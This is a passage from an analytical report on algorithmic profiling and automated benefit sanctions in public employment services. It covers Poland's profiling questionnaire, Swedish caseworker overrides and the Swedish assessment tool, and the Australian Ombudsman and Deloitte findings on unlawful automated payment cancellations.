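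Software can also leave caseworkers with more discretion than its designers intended. A Danish caseworker said the loose categories in her system gave her "artistic freedom" to interpret them. In France, Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi found that advisers used the same profiling tool in three ways. Some ignored it and typed in the data afterwards, some compared it with their own diagnosis, and others relied on it for most of the diagnosis. Older advisers with public-servant status resisted it most.

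The studies contain less about clients' experiences, and most of it comes from staff. Caseworkers reported that some clients had no suitable device or refused to deal with a computer. Danish caseworkers also doubted that anyone, or any program, ought to predict people's futures. Sirman-Winkler and colleagues write that researchers often choose a system because it has caused a scandal, so the literature may miss tools that work well without attracting attention.

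### Poland's three profiles

Poland has the best-documented case of profiling in daily use, although it is not among the six countries in the review. From 2014 to 2019, every local labour office there sorted its clients with the same set of 24 questions. The software took eight answers, such as age, gender and education, from the client's file. A caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists, and could not skip any.

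The software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that a client was supposedly harder to employ. Some points counted towards "distance from the labour market" and others towards "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The software added up each set, multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the result with set boundaries to suggest one of three profiles. The shares in this table come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by a Berlin research institute:

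| Profile | Share of clients | What clients could get | Limits and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some profile II services if justified | No general access to the profile II services |
| II | 65% | Placement, counselling, training, help with moving, subsidised work or self-employment | Places depended on funding; refusing to cooperate could cost all entitlements |
| III | 33% | Optional or outsourced programmes, which hardly existed | No regular programmes, and no duty to look for work |

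Several questions measured attitudes as much as prospects. The caseworker had to enter one main reason for registering. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* points out that wanting health insurance or benefits counted against the client's employability. Both were legal entitlements, and health insurance was the only social protection open to every registered client. Another question was what the client would do to improve the chance of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids, and commuting for longer than the law required. In its handbook, the ministry told staff to treat any answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign.

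Officials and labour-office staff agreed on the questions and the first version of the points in discussion. A statistician later adjusted the formula so that 20% of clients would fall in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The boundaries between profiles were therefore based on target shares, not on a forecast of who would find work. In 2015 the ministry changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. It expected this to move more than 10% of the country's unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people, into a different profile without any change in their circumstances.

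The shares HIIG published are far from either target, and profile I is almost empty. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards because the data about clients were unreliable and the developers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for the tool, because it made no predictions that could be checked against later events.

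Polish profiling could still misjudge people, and errors had unusually direct consequences because the profile itself determined what help they could request. Suppose Marta, the invented payroll clerk with the back injury, registers in Poland in 2016. When the caseworker asks for her main reason for registering, she truthfully says health insurance, because her back needs treatment. If the extra points for that answer put her in profile III, she cannot apply for a bookkeeping course, however good her prospects in payroll. In Flanders, by contrast, a wrong score changes the order in which caseworkers phone people.

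Caseworkers could change the profile the system suggested, but they rarely did. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, cite official statistics in which staff accepted the suggested profile in 99.4% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, report that caseworkers corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

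These figures understate how much staff intervened, because a caseworker could change the answers instead of the result. HIIG describes three habits among staff: treating the computer's result as final, using it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and adjusting the profile to what the client hoped for. Clients also tried to game the questions. A caseworker who entered a more suitable "main reason" might have got Marta onto her course. Her file would then have shown an accepted profile and no override, although the profile was based on an invented answer. Anyone who later used such records to test or improve the tool would have relied on invented answers.

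The ministry kept the scoring secret, so clients had to guess at it. The interview questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, intervened, and the points became public only after a court judgment. Clients could not appeal against their profiles, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They formally had to consent to profiling, but those who refused lost their unemployed status and with it their public health care. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis on procedural grounds.

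### How agencies defend profiling

Job programmes in Poland were scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered clients took part in one. The law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90% of the unemployed, so it was almost no help to offices in choosing between clients. The Polish ministry argued that the questionnaire made local offices apply the same criteria. It defended the secrecy of the scoring by saying that clients would manipulate their answers if they knew the points.

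Staff who helped to design the tool believed that most people in profile III had registered to get health insurance and did not want a job, so excluding them would free places for others. Some saw the questionnaire as a way around a law that they thought was bad but could not change. Their view of how to spend a small budget may have been sensible, but the ministry decided who should go without help when it set the 20–60–20 split, and neither parliament nor the public knew that it had done so.

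French managers responded to resistance by dropping the word "profiling", which had caused tension, and describing the software as an aid to the adviser's decision. They also added explanations of which characteristics had produced a score. Delpierre and colleagues found that acceptance grew as the agency changed its recruitment and employment terms. New advisers got nine days of training, mostly on the IT systems, and so had less professional judgement to weigh against a score.

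*The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) offers a framework for studying how agencies justify profiling systems, how others contest them and which compromises result. The French arrangement looks like one of these compromises, because the agency kept its score but left the decision to the adviser, though clients gained little. AUTO-WELF (2025), a European research project on automation in welfare, argues for more democratic control of these systems and points out that caseworkers must keep adapting to new software while their tasks and responsibilities change.

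### What jobseekers wanted

The Polish ministry did not involve unemployed people in designing the questionnaire, which is common. By contrast, in October 2021 Scott and colleagues invited 13 unemployed migrants in Berlin to say what they wanted from an employment service. The participants were aged 27 to 57 and came from ten countries, including Syria, Somalia, Afghanistan and Poland. Most were refugees, and each participant received €25. The researchers had already held an online workshop in which academics, developers, officials and campaigners discussed the Dutch and Austrian systems.

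The participants wrote answers to prompts, discussed them in three groups and drew new functions onto large screenshots of the German agency's website. These functions were modest: a faster way to find current vacancies, applications sent directly from their account, and a chat with a counsellor. In discussion they asked for contact with a person, real guidance about the German labour market and someone who would see them as a whole human being. Some said they had got funding for a course only after persuading a counsellor face to face.

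The jobseekers would accept profiling if the agency used it to guide each person better, and not to refuse anybody help. The Polish questionnaire fails that standard, however accurate it is. Scott and colleagues conclude that small technical adjustments would not give jobseekers what they want as long as agencies use profiling mainly to ration resources.

Thirteen people are too few to represent the unemployed, or even migrants in Berlin. The employment service was paying for all of them to attend the same 18-month training programme, so the workshop included nobody the service had turned down for that course. Someone who had lost a place because of a score might have been less relaxed about profiling, and a person who found counsellors prejudiced might have preferred a computer.

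The HECAT project's *Labour Market Visibility* (2023) reports on MyLabourMarket, a website that the project developed and piloted with Slovenia's employment service. The website comes close to what the Berlin group described. It shows clients the pay, security, working hours and other features of jobs in different occupations, and how long people like them tend to stay unemployed. One of its two estimates of time unemployed compares occupations, and the other uses 12 facts about the client. The client sees a range of durations instead of a label such as "high risk".

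Agencies commonly calculate such estimates without showing them to clients. Professionals told the project team that the figures might dishearten people. The team showed more than 40 people their personal estimates and reports that all of them found the information insightful and encouraging, and that it seemed, if anything, to reduce anxiety. The brief is the project's own account of a small pilot. It describes no comparison group and does not report whether anyone found work sooner.

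The design does change the consequences of a mistake. If MyLabourMarket shows Marta an estimate of four months without work and she needs nine to find a job, she may plan badly or turn down a job she should have taken, but she does not lose access to a course. However, a website cannot give her a course, and an agency with too few places still has to choose who gets them. HECAT also calls for caseworkers to be available to explain the figures, especially to people who struggle with digital services, and this takes staff time that agencies say they lack.

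### Trusting a score too much or too little

Poland is the clearest example of staff accepting a score too readily. Staff should seldom overrule a tool that is usually right, but the Polish profiles rested on unreliable data and a formula designed to put fixed shares of clients in each category. Caseworkers who checked the profiles properly would have found reasons to disagree far more often than in one case out of 25, unless they were quietly correcting clients' answers instead.

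In Sweden, staff disregarded advice that would have helped. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The employment service's algorithm recommended that each client either search for work independently or join a programme. Clients booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so the match was more or less by chance.

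When caseworkers choose which clients to leave to search for work alone, the better they are at picking those with the best prospects, the larger the share who will find work. Rambjer estimated what that share would have been if the algorithm had picked the same number of clients. The caseworkers' choices did worse by 1.3 percentage points, with a rate of roughly 58% instead of 59%. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Total employment was also lower among the clients of caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more often.

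The algorithm they failed to beat classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the agency replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The algorithm relied heavily on the client's postcode. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained a note of a job or course that was missing from the registers used to train it.

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they overruled a recommendation for job-search assistance. When they said the client would soon find work anyway, they did better than chance. Rambjer infers that many overrides served other aims, one of which may have been a different balance of places between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers moved places towards people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and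 did not change among immigrants.

Caseworkers may also have been respecting clients' wishes, as instructed. The study records only whether clients were employed, not whether they had a good reason for avoiding a programme. The sample leaves out people who went to a local office because they had no electronic ID or needed an interpreter, and their circumstances may be the hardest to judge from a database. The employment result is also puzzling, because the Rusta och matcha trial found no lasting gain from this kind of help. Perhaps the help benefited some clients and held others back, and caseworkers chose the wrong ones.

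The Swiss caseworkers who ignored their targeting system may have been right to do so, as may the French advisers who dismissed their profiling tool as useless. To show that staff have disregarded a useful score, a researcher needs to compare results, as Rambjer did.

### When a human check is real

Lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to protect people from automated decisions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change the output. Polish caseworkers formally had that authority for five years but rarely used it. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that researchers have focused too much on the mental habits that make people defer to computers. It finds that policy, office organisation, professional standards and the technology also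 determine whether staff can oversee a score.

Time is the most obvious constraint on counsellors. In parts of Austria, their meetings with clients lasted about ten minutes, and Scott and colleagues warn that the computer's "second opinion" can then easily become the counsellor's starting point. Greek counsellors, whose meetings can be nearly as short, face the same risk.

Caseworkers also need enough information to check a recommendation. In Sweden they saw only the recommendation, so they could not tell a client just below the cut-off from one far below it. They could correct the inputs and run the algorithm again, which helps if the file contains a mistake. The explanations added in France help when the file is correct but the conclusion is odd. Neither helps if the database has no field for the decisive fact, such as a sick parent.

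Caseworkers can find it harder to override an algorithm in one direction than in the other. In 2022 a Swedish caseworker could move a client out of job-search assistance by recording a reason, although the agency strongly advised against it. Moving a client into it against the algorithm's recommendation required a committee's approval. If a client refused a programme that the caseworker had confirmed, a separate unit could impose a sanction.

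Disagreeing also took more effort than agreeing, because Polish staff had to justify a profile only if they changed it. Recording reasons is worthwhile, because Rambjer could not have studied the Swedish overrides so closely without them. But an agency could ask for a short reason whether caseworkers accept or change the result, or have them enter their own assessment before they see the score. Either would take more time, and staff might soon enter a stock phrase.

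In *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, Tuite (2026) draws on the HECAT pilots to ask who counts as the expert once employment services rely on AI. The client is an obvious candidate to be the expert on some of the facts. Marta knows that she left nursing years ago, and could correct her file in a minute if the agency showed it to her. The caseworker would then be checking a more accurate record.

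Override rates cannot show whether caseworkers catch the system's errors. Caseworkers might override only 1% of results because the model is excellent, because they are inattentive, or because people in the office alter the answers beforehand. An agency could learn more by adding test files with known errors, such as an old occupation code or a missing qualification, to its caseworkers' queues and counting how many they catch. It would also need to include some correct files that look odd, or staff could pass the test by overruling everything.

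## Official investigations of payments stopped by software

A human check can also fail because nobody asks the official the right question. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian officials asked jobseekers why they had missed an appointment or failed to meet another requirement. If an official found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, a computer system could cancel the person's benefit. The law also required the official to decide whether cancellation was a suitable response for that person, but officials skipped this step throughout this period.

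The system is part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in July 2018 to enforce its benefit conditions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Providers, the outside organisations that the department pays to help people find work, make most day-to-day decisions. Their staff write each client's job plan, book appointments and record failures to meet the plan.

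### From the first demerit to cancellation

A client starts in the Green Zone. Her first failure without a valid reason brings a demerit, or penalty point, and moves her to the Warning Zone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, sets out what can follow:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
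|---|---|---|
| Third demerit | First capability review (an interview) | Provider |
| Fifth demerit | Second capability review (an assessment) | Services Australia |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
| Second failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | Cancellation, a four-week wait and a new application | Services Australia |

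The capability reviews check whether the job plan demands more than the client can manage. If it does, she returns to the Green Zone. Otherwise, she stays in the Warning Zone after the first review and enters the Penalty Zone after the second. She can also return to the Green Zone by meeting every requirement for six months in the Warning Zone or three months in the Penalty Zone. After a cancellation and the four-week wait, she restarts at the beginning of the Penalty Zone.

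Suspensions run alongside this sequence. In the Green and Warning Zones, a client who misses a requirement has five business days to give a valid reason or "reconnect" (complete a task such as attending a new appointment). Her payment stops only if she does neither. In the Penalty Zone, it stops immediately after a missed requirement. A suspended client can get her payment back in full if she reconnects, but it can be cancelled if she does not do so within four weeks. This cancellation is separate from the three penalties in the table.

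The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that some failures related to job vacancies are "fast-tracked". This happens when a client does not act on a job referral, does not attend a job interview, or behaves inappropriately at one. A client with fewer than three demerits then goes straight to the provider's review, and a client with three or four goes straight to Services Australia's review.

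Suppose Marta, the invented payroll clerk, is in Australia and has no demerits. If she misses an appointment, she gets one demerit and is still two short of a review. But if her proof of applying to the care home fails to upload, she can go directly to the first review. If the provider then finds her capable and a second upload fails, she could face Services Australia's assessment after two failures instead of five. The provider can stop this at either point by accepting her confirmation e-mail.

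People the employment service considers more job-ready use an online service, and the rest have a provider. In May 2025, 29% of clients were online. According to the department, only clients with a provider can receive financial penalties. Online clients move to a provider if they collect five demerits in six months and Services Australia finds them capable of meeting their requirements.

### From "must" to "may"

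Before 8 April 2022, the law said an official "must" reduce or cancel a client's payment, as set out in the table, if the client had failed persistently and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", so the official could let a client who met both conditions keep her money. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

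The software continued to work as before. When a client in the Penalty Zone failed for the third time, an officer at Services Australia investigated whether she had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The system gave the officer no opportunity to decide against cancellation, and the Ombudsman found that officers did not consider whether to do so.

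Australian law allows the department to use computer programs for social security decisions, so automation was not unlawful in itself. A clerk following the same procedure on paper would have made the same mistake. The cancellation would still be unlawful even if the records were accurate and the client had missed the appointment for no good reason.

The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice better, so nobody had planned to change the process. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would mean. The lawyers did not consider how the wording would affect automated cancellations.

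Services Australia nearly found the problem in April 2021, when it saw a draft of the bill, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, the department wrote that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to parliament a month later.

The law parliament passed contained a broad discretion, and the agencies had to apply it as written, whatever the department had intended. The department's account of its intentions may still be accurate, and the explanatory memorandum also said that no change of process was expected.

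### Ten months from warning to pause

Both agencies had quality checks. The department reviewed demerits and clients' compliance histories, trained providers, and tested new software releases against its business rules, the detailed instructions that programmers turn into code. Services Australia checked whether decisions followed legislation and policy. These checks could detect an officer who ignored a medical certificate or software that departed from the business rules, but they were unlikely to detect this fault because both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. To find it, someone had to compare the business rules with the current wording of the Act.

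Outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising the department on something else. The two Ombudsman reports give these dates:

- **September 2023:** the department learns that the cancellations may be unlawful.
- **March 2024:** it receives draft legal advice.
- **4 July 2024:** its secretary, the department's most senior official, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement.
- **27 November 2024:** officials brief the Ombudsman.
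- **26 February 2025:** the secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected.
- **5 June 2025:** the department starts contacting them.

The department took almost six weeks just to request formal advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, when the legal risk was still uncertain, but thought the department knew enough by March 2024 to act without delay. By waiting, the department left the risk of an unlawful decision with people whose benefit was already below the poverty line.

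### The people affected and their compensation

The 985 cancellations affected 964 people, because some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of clients in the provider-run service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading and language.

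At the last step, the software cancelled the payment of everyone without an accepted excuse, whatever group they belonged to. These groups must therefore have become over-represented earlier, through who received demerits, who passed through the capability reviews and whose excuses officials accepted. The totals cannot show how much each stage contributed. But a final decision that took people's circumstances into account could still have protected some of them.

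The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. It found enough information in its own records to recommend compensation for 603 people. It asked the other 361 for more information, and 54 replied. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a combined A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit.

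Going by these figures and the department's own test, about two thirds of the 964 people would probably have kept their payments if the missing step had been carried out. The department had expected the amendment to have no effect.

The Ombudsman called this approach to compensation unfair because people had to find evidence about events up to three years old, although the agencies had made the mistake and then delayed telling them. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a second claim, and nobody had done so by December 2025. The Ombudsman wanted the department to ask about all losses, including stress, before deciding how much to pay.

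DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department.

### How often reviewers rejected providers' decisions

All 964 people had a provider when they lost their payments, and a provider's decisions may have put them in the Penalty Zone in the first place. The Ombudsman's second report therefore looked at what happened when somebody checked those decisions:

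| What reviewers checked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18,170 failures reported in the Penalty Zone | April 2022 – July 2024 | Services Australia rejected 27% |
| Failures that moved clients into the Penalty Zone | July 2022 – July 2024 | The department removed 17% |
| Fast-tracked failures | July 2022 – July 2024 | The department removed 18% |
| 3,820 capability assessments | July – September 2024 | Services Australia found 51% of clients unable to meet their job plans |

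The 27% comes to about 4,900 reported failures. In the two years to July 2024, the most common reasons for rejecting a report were a medical condition (21%) and confusion about what the client had to do or when (21%). A major personal crisis accounted for another 10%. In 7% of the rejected cases there had been no failure, for example because nobody had notified the client properly or because the client had arrived on time. Another 8% were in a category that covers both wrongly reported failures and unforeseeable transport problems. False records therefore explain only a minority of the rejections. More often the client had missed the requirement, but for a reason the provider had not known about or accepted.

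These rates cover only reviewed cases, so they do not show that a quarter of all demerits were wrong. New information can also change a result even if the provider made no mistake. About 60% of the clients whom Services Australia found unable to meet their plans had disclosed something new. An early draft described these assessments as overturning providers' decisions. The Ombudsman changed the wording after Services Australia objected that an assessment determines whether the plan suits the client, not whether each demerit was justified.

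Even so, it is worrying that so much new information appeared so late. The Ombudsman's staff reviewed interviews from the later stages and found that providers' notes were often minimal or generic. The result depended heavily on whether clients could argue their own case and would tell a stranger about illness or family troubles. A client who found this hard could enter the Penalty Zone with a plan she had never been able to meet.

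She would also have few ways to challenge the decision. Services Australia does not review demerits, and sends clients who dispute one back to the provider or to the department. Nobody can appeal the result of a capability assessment. In the Penalty Zone, each reported failure stops the payment before anyone investigates it, and Services Australia later rejected 27% of these reports. The Ombudsman recommended giving clients in the Penalty Zone the same five days as everyone else. Services Australia did not accept this, saying the decision belonged to the department.

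The department did little to police its providers. From July 2022 to April 2024, it asked none of them to explain inappropriate use of the framework, and from May to July 2024 it asked 29. It first told the Ombudsman that it had an app that raised an alert when, for instance, a provider's demerits suddenly increased, but later said the app was unfinished.

### What the IT review found

In December 2024 the department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the software followed the law and the department's policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that nobody could give an assurance that the software did. No document connected the Act, the policy, the business rules and the code, so staff had to reconstruct a case to find out why the system had treated a client as it did.

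Deloitte compared 368 business rules with the code. It judged that 83 (23%) had a clear basis in law or policy and worked as specified. Another 192 were only partly in place or only partly supported. For 62 rules, either the legal basis was missing or Deloitte could not find the rule in the software, and for 31 it found no evidence either way. Deloitte acknowledges that these judgements were partly subjective because the documentation was so poor. The findings show how badly the department understood its own system, but not that three quarters of the rules harmed clients.

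Years of quick fixes had made the code hard to understand. Programmers often wrote changes directly into it instead of adjusting the part designed to hold the rules, sometimes without consulting lawyers or policy staff. The system could mark a client's case as complex, which might reduce her obligations but did not limit the penalties for failing to meet them.

Deloitte also reports that it received no record of a human decision, even where the law required an official to use judgement. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of Services Australia officers interviewing clients, so people took part in some decisions. But the department could not show from its own records who had made each decision or why.

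The investigations describe several separate faults:

| Fault | When | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation without considering whether it was appropriate | April 2022 – July 2024 | 985 decisions, 964 people |
| Two errors that kept clients in the Penalty Zone too long | From July 2018; repaired August–September 2023 | 1,165 people |
| An error caused by those repairs, which kept clients in the zone after a demerit was removed | Found February 2024; repaired April 2024 | 73 people, 99 penalties |
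| Clients entered the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | July 2018 – June 2024 | 88 people |
| Clients had two days too few to reconnect | Found September 2024 | Still unknown in November 2024 |
| The system went on cancelling payments under the reconnection rule after the secretary had paused it | October – December 2024 | 45 people |

Adding these numbers together would be misleading, because one person could appear in several rows and the rows count different harms, such as being in the Penalty Zone too long and losing four weeks' benefit. The 45 people in the last row also lost their payments under a different legal power from the 964 in the first.

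Deloitte writes that the oldest errors went undetected for more than five years, but according to the Ombudsman's timeline, the department's IT staff found the first in April 2020 and the second in June 2021. Other staff discovered the resulting penalties only in July 2023. By that account, the department knew about both errors for at least two years before repairing them.

Deloitte adds up the second, third and fourth rows to get 1,326 people, calculates an error rate below 0.01%, and argues that such a low rate would not justify suspending the whole framework. But 1,326 is 0.2% of the about 640,000 cases the system handled each month. The rate falls below 0.01% only if the same person counts as a new case every month for years. Most of those cases were never close to a penalty, whereas 6,895 people received one in 2023–24. The calculation also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations,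 because in those cases the software did what its programmers had intended.

Deloitte reissued its report in September 2025 to correct citations and the summary of a court case, and said the findings had not changed. A separate legal review examined whether officials and software made decisions lawfully. The department told the Ombudsman in 2025 that the review's emerging advice shared themes with the other investigations. The department said neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes "sufficiently translate[d]" the law into decisions and software.

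None of the faults in the table came from matching or prediction. Most came from code that did not reflect the law or policy, and the 45 late cancellations came from a failure to carry out the pause. Bad records and poor judgement played a larger part in the providers' decisions. Matching could have contributed to the fast-tracked failures if providers referred people to unsuitable vacancies, but the 18% the department removed also include missed interviews and behaviour at interviews. The investigators did not examine how providers chose the vacancies.

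### The powers that have resumed

The department paused further powers during the reviews. Cancellations under the reconnection rule officially stopped in September 2024. In March 2025 the department also paused the one- and two-week penalties, as well as cancellations for people who lost a job through their own conduct. Demerits and ordinary suspensions continued.

Two powers resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. The department can again cancel payments when people do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspend payments when people refuse suitable work or do not start a job they have accepted. It expects the remaining powers to return in early 2027. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the remaining powers were more complex to bring back into line with the law, Shepparton News reported.

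In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan promised in August 2026 that no power would resume until he was satisfied that the processes and software would work lawfully. He made the October restart conditional on software changes, testing and better guidance for decision-makers. For the remaining powers, the government has committed to human involvement in key decisions and to the proper use of discretion where the law requires it. The commitment on discretion matters more, because an official already took part in the unlawful cancellations.

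Welfare groups had asked the government not to restart the cancellations. They argued that legal questions remained unresolved and that weak safeguards could leave people without money for food or rent, according to *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), an article in The Point, which the Australia Institute think tank runs. One of the groups, the Antipoverty Centre, published a guide to help clients challenge what providers tell them.

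The groups also cite more than 80,000 cancellations in a year. This cannot refer to the penalty for persistent failures, which led to 985 cancellations in 27 months, but it could refer to the reconnection rule. Providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24. If one in 17 of those suspensions had ended in cancellation, the total would be about 80,000. This makes the figure plausible but does not confirm it.

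A count of 80,000 cancellations would not show how many were unlawful or how many people were left without money, since some clients may have found work and stopped responding. A Guardian headline from September 2025 put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman cited the article when noting concerns about the reconnection rule, but had not investigated those cancellations. If the groups' figure is right, the rule that resumed in October ends far more payments than the rule that led to the 964 cases.

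The department began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026. It uses its records to identify those most likely to qualify, and others can apply without an invitation. Claims can now cover direct financial losses and non-financial losses. But in the first round, only 54 of the 361 people the department asked for information replied, so a scheme that still requires people to apply could miss many of those who lost money.

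The 2022 Act that introduced the discretion also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. This safeguard is more than four years late. The department drafted a framework but postponed it after the public inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, because it wanted to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought the department should have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary. The department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses after the two powers had resumed.

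Alongside that draft, Duggan announced guidelines to help clients recognise when work may be unsuitable for health or safety reasons. The guidelines could help someone like Marta, whose back injury makes lifting patients unsafe, now that refusing a job can again stop her payment.

### Sweden's activity reports

Sweden had an earlier and much larger failure with its automated checks of jobseekers' monthly activity reports. The software made about 500,000 decisions on warnings or sanctions, of which an estimated 10 to 15% (50,000 to 75,000) were probably wrong. The employment service shut the system down.

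The number of people affected must be smaller than the number of decisions, because clients report every month and one person can receive several decisions. The number who wrongly lost money is smaller still, since a warning does not reduce anyone's benefit. But a wrong warning can cost a client money later, because Swedish sanctions become more severe with each lapse. At her next lapse, she can lose a day's benefit when she should only have received a first warning. To correct this, an agency has to review each person's decisions in order rather than simply delete the wrong ones.

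An overall error rate combines errors caused by faulty code with those caused by faulty records. In the parliamentary ombudsman's 2016 case, code without faults would still have treated the July report as missing, because the report had not been registered. Neither kind of fault involves job matching or predicting who will find work.

The Swedish and Australian errors are also of different kinds, so comparing 50,000 with 985 does not show which agency's software was worse. All 985 Australian cancellations were unlawful because officials had skipped a required decision, although some of those clients might have lost their payments anyway. The Swedish estimate covers decisions that were probably wrong.

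In 2020, the Swedish National Audit Office found that automated decisions had often made government agencies more efficient and improved legal certainty, but that the agencies did not control them well enough. The auditors studied parental benefit, income tax and driving-licence permits, so their findings do not show that automated benefit sanctions work well. Tax and parental benefit decisions often rest on amounts and dates an agency already holds, while an unemployment sanction can depend on why somebody missed a meeting.

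The later Swedish check that IAF examined left doubtful reports to staff, so a mistake by the software was more likely to let an inadequate report through than to stop someone's benefit.

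## Decision letters and internal documents: what clients are told

Official investigators can demand an agency's files and question its staff, but other people have to rely on the letters clients receive, the documents employees leak and journalists' findings. Comparing a decision letter with a technical description of the software shows whether the agency explained its decision accurately. An internal presentation shows what managers wanted a tool to do, though they may change the plan before anyone builds the tool.

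Such evidence cannot show how often a tool is wrong. A journalist who finds ten clients with absurd scores may not know whether the agency scored a hundred people or a million, and clients with sensible scores have no reason to contact a newspaper. A letter or a leaked plan also cannot show whether clients later found work or lost benefit. Answering those questions requires agency records or trials.

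### How Sweden's tool sorts clients

Since 2020, the Swedish employment service has used a "statistical assessment tool" to help decide who gets a place on Rusta och matcha, the programme that showed no lasting gain in employment in its trial. The government had ordered such a tool in 2019 to make assessments more consistent and accurate. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) describes the first version, using public reports and e-mails from the agency.

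The tool used 26 pieces of information. Some were about the client, such as age, gender, education and earlier unemployment. Others were about the client's postal area, including its levels of unemployment, income, education and citizenship. Two people with identical work histories could therefore get different scores because of where they lived.

The developers trained a neural network on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers, collected over ten years, to estimate the probabilities of 14 employment situations. The tool then added the probability of having a permanent job within six months to that of having a temporary or part-time one.

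That sum did not settle the matter. A separate rule combined it with the length of time the client had already been unemployed, and produced one of three results:

| Result | The agency's assumption | Place on the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Too near to the job market | The client needs little support | No |
| Suitable | The client needs a moderate amount of support | Yes |
| Too far from the job market | The client needs more support than the programme gives | No |

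The tool always placed a client further from the job market if they had a lower chance of finding work or had been unemployed for longer. In one of Berman's examples, a 50-year-old has a 40% chance of finding work within six months but has been unemployed for only two weeks. The tool classifies this person as too near to the job market, although its own estimate implies a 60% chance that they will still be out of work after six months.

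Agency staff set the boundaries between the results and occasionally adjusted them, partly to keep the number of participants within budget. A client could be rated "too far from the job market" in March and suitable in April, with no change in her circumstances, because the agency had more places to fill.

Caseworkers discussed the programme with the client in a meeting, where they saw a ranked list of ten factors alongside the tool's recommendation. They were instructed to follow the recommendation in most cases. Some were reluctant to ask for a refusal to be reversed because the working group that had to approve reversals rarely made exceptions. With an earlier Swedish tool, the agency had told caseworkers to consider the recommendation carefully but also to use their professional judgement.

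This version was 68% accurate. The agency's analysts also tried two simpler models that people can follow step by step. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each factor, was 66% accurate, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models was 74% accurate. The agency therefore gained little or no accuracy by using a model that nobody could explain.

These figures hold only if every model recommends the same number of places. Berman notes that without that limit, a rule that gave everyone a place would have been more accurate than any of the models. The 68% figure does not apply to the algorithm in use since April 2023.

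### The explanations in the letters

The agency sent a letter with reasons to every client who got a place. Clients it turned down, who were the most likely to want to challenge the decision, received written reasons only if they asked.

The software wrote the reasons from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change them. Berman analysed the template's wording, using an example from an agency training presentation, and compared it with how the decisions were made. His standards, that clients should be able to understand an explanation and act on it, came from the workshop with unemployed migrants in Berlin. Because he did not collect a sample of letters or interview clients, the study can show where the text was unclear or wrong, but not how many people it misled. It focuses on letters offering a place, though Berman thinks most of the analysis also applies to refusals.

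In the example, the agency explains that it has used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market". It then tells the client that a supervisor at one of the programme's providers would help most, and lists four factors that contributed to the assessment: the length of the current unemployment, earlier unemployment, city of residence and working time. Several parts of this gave a false or incomplete picture:

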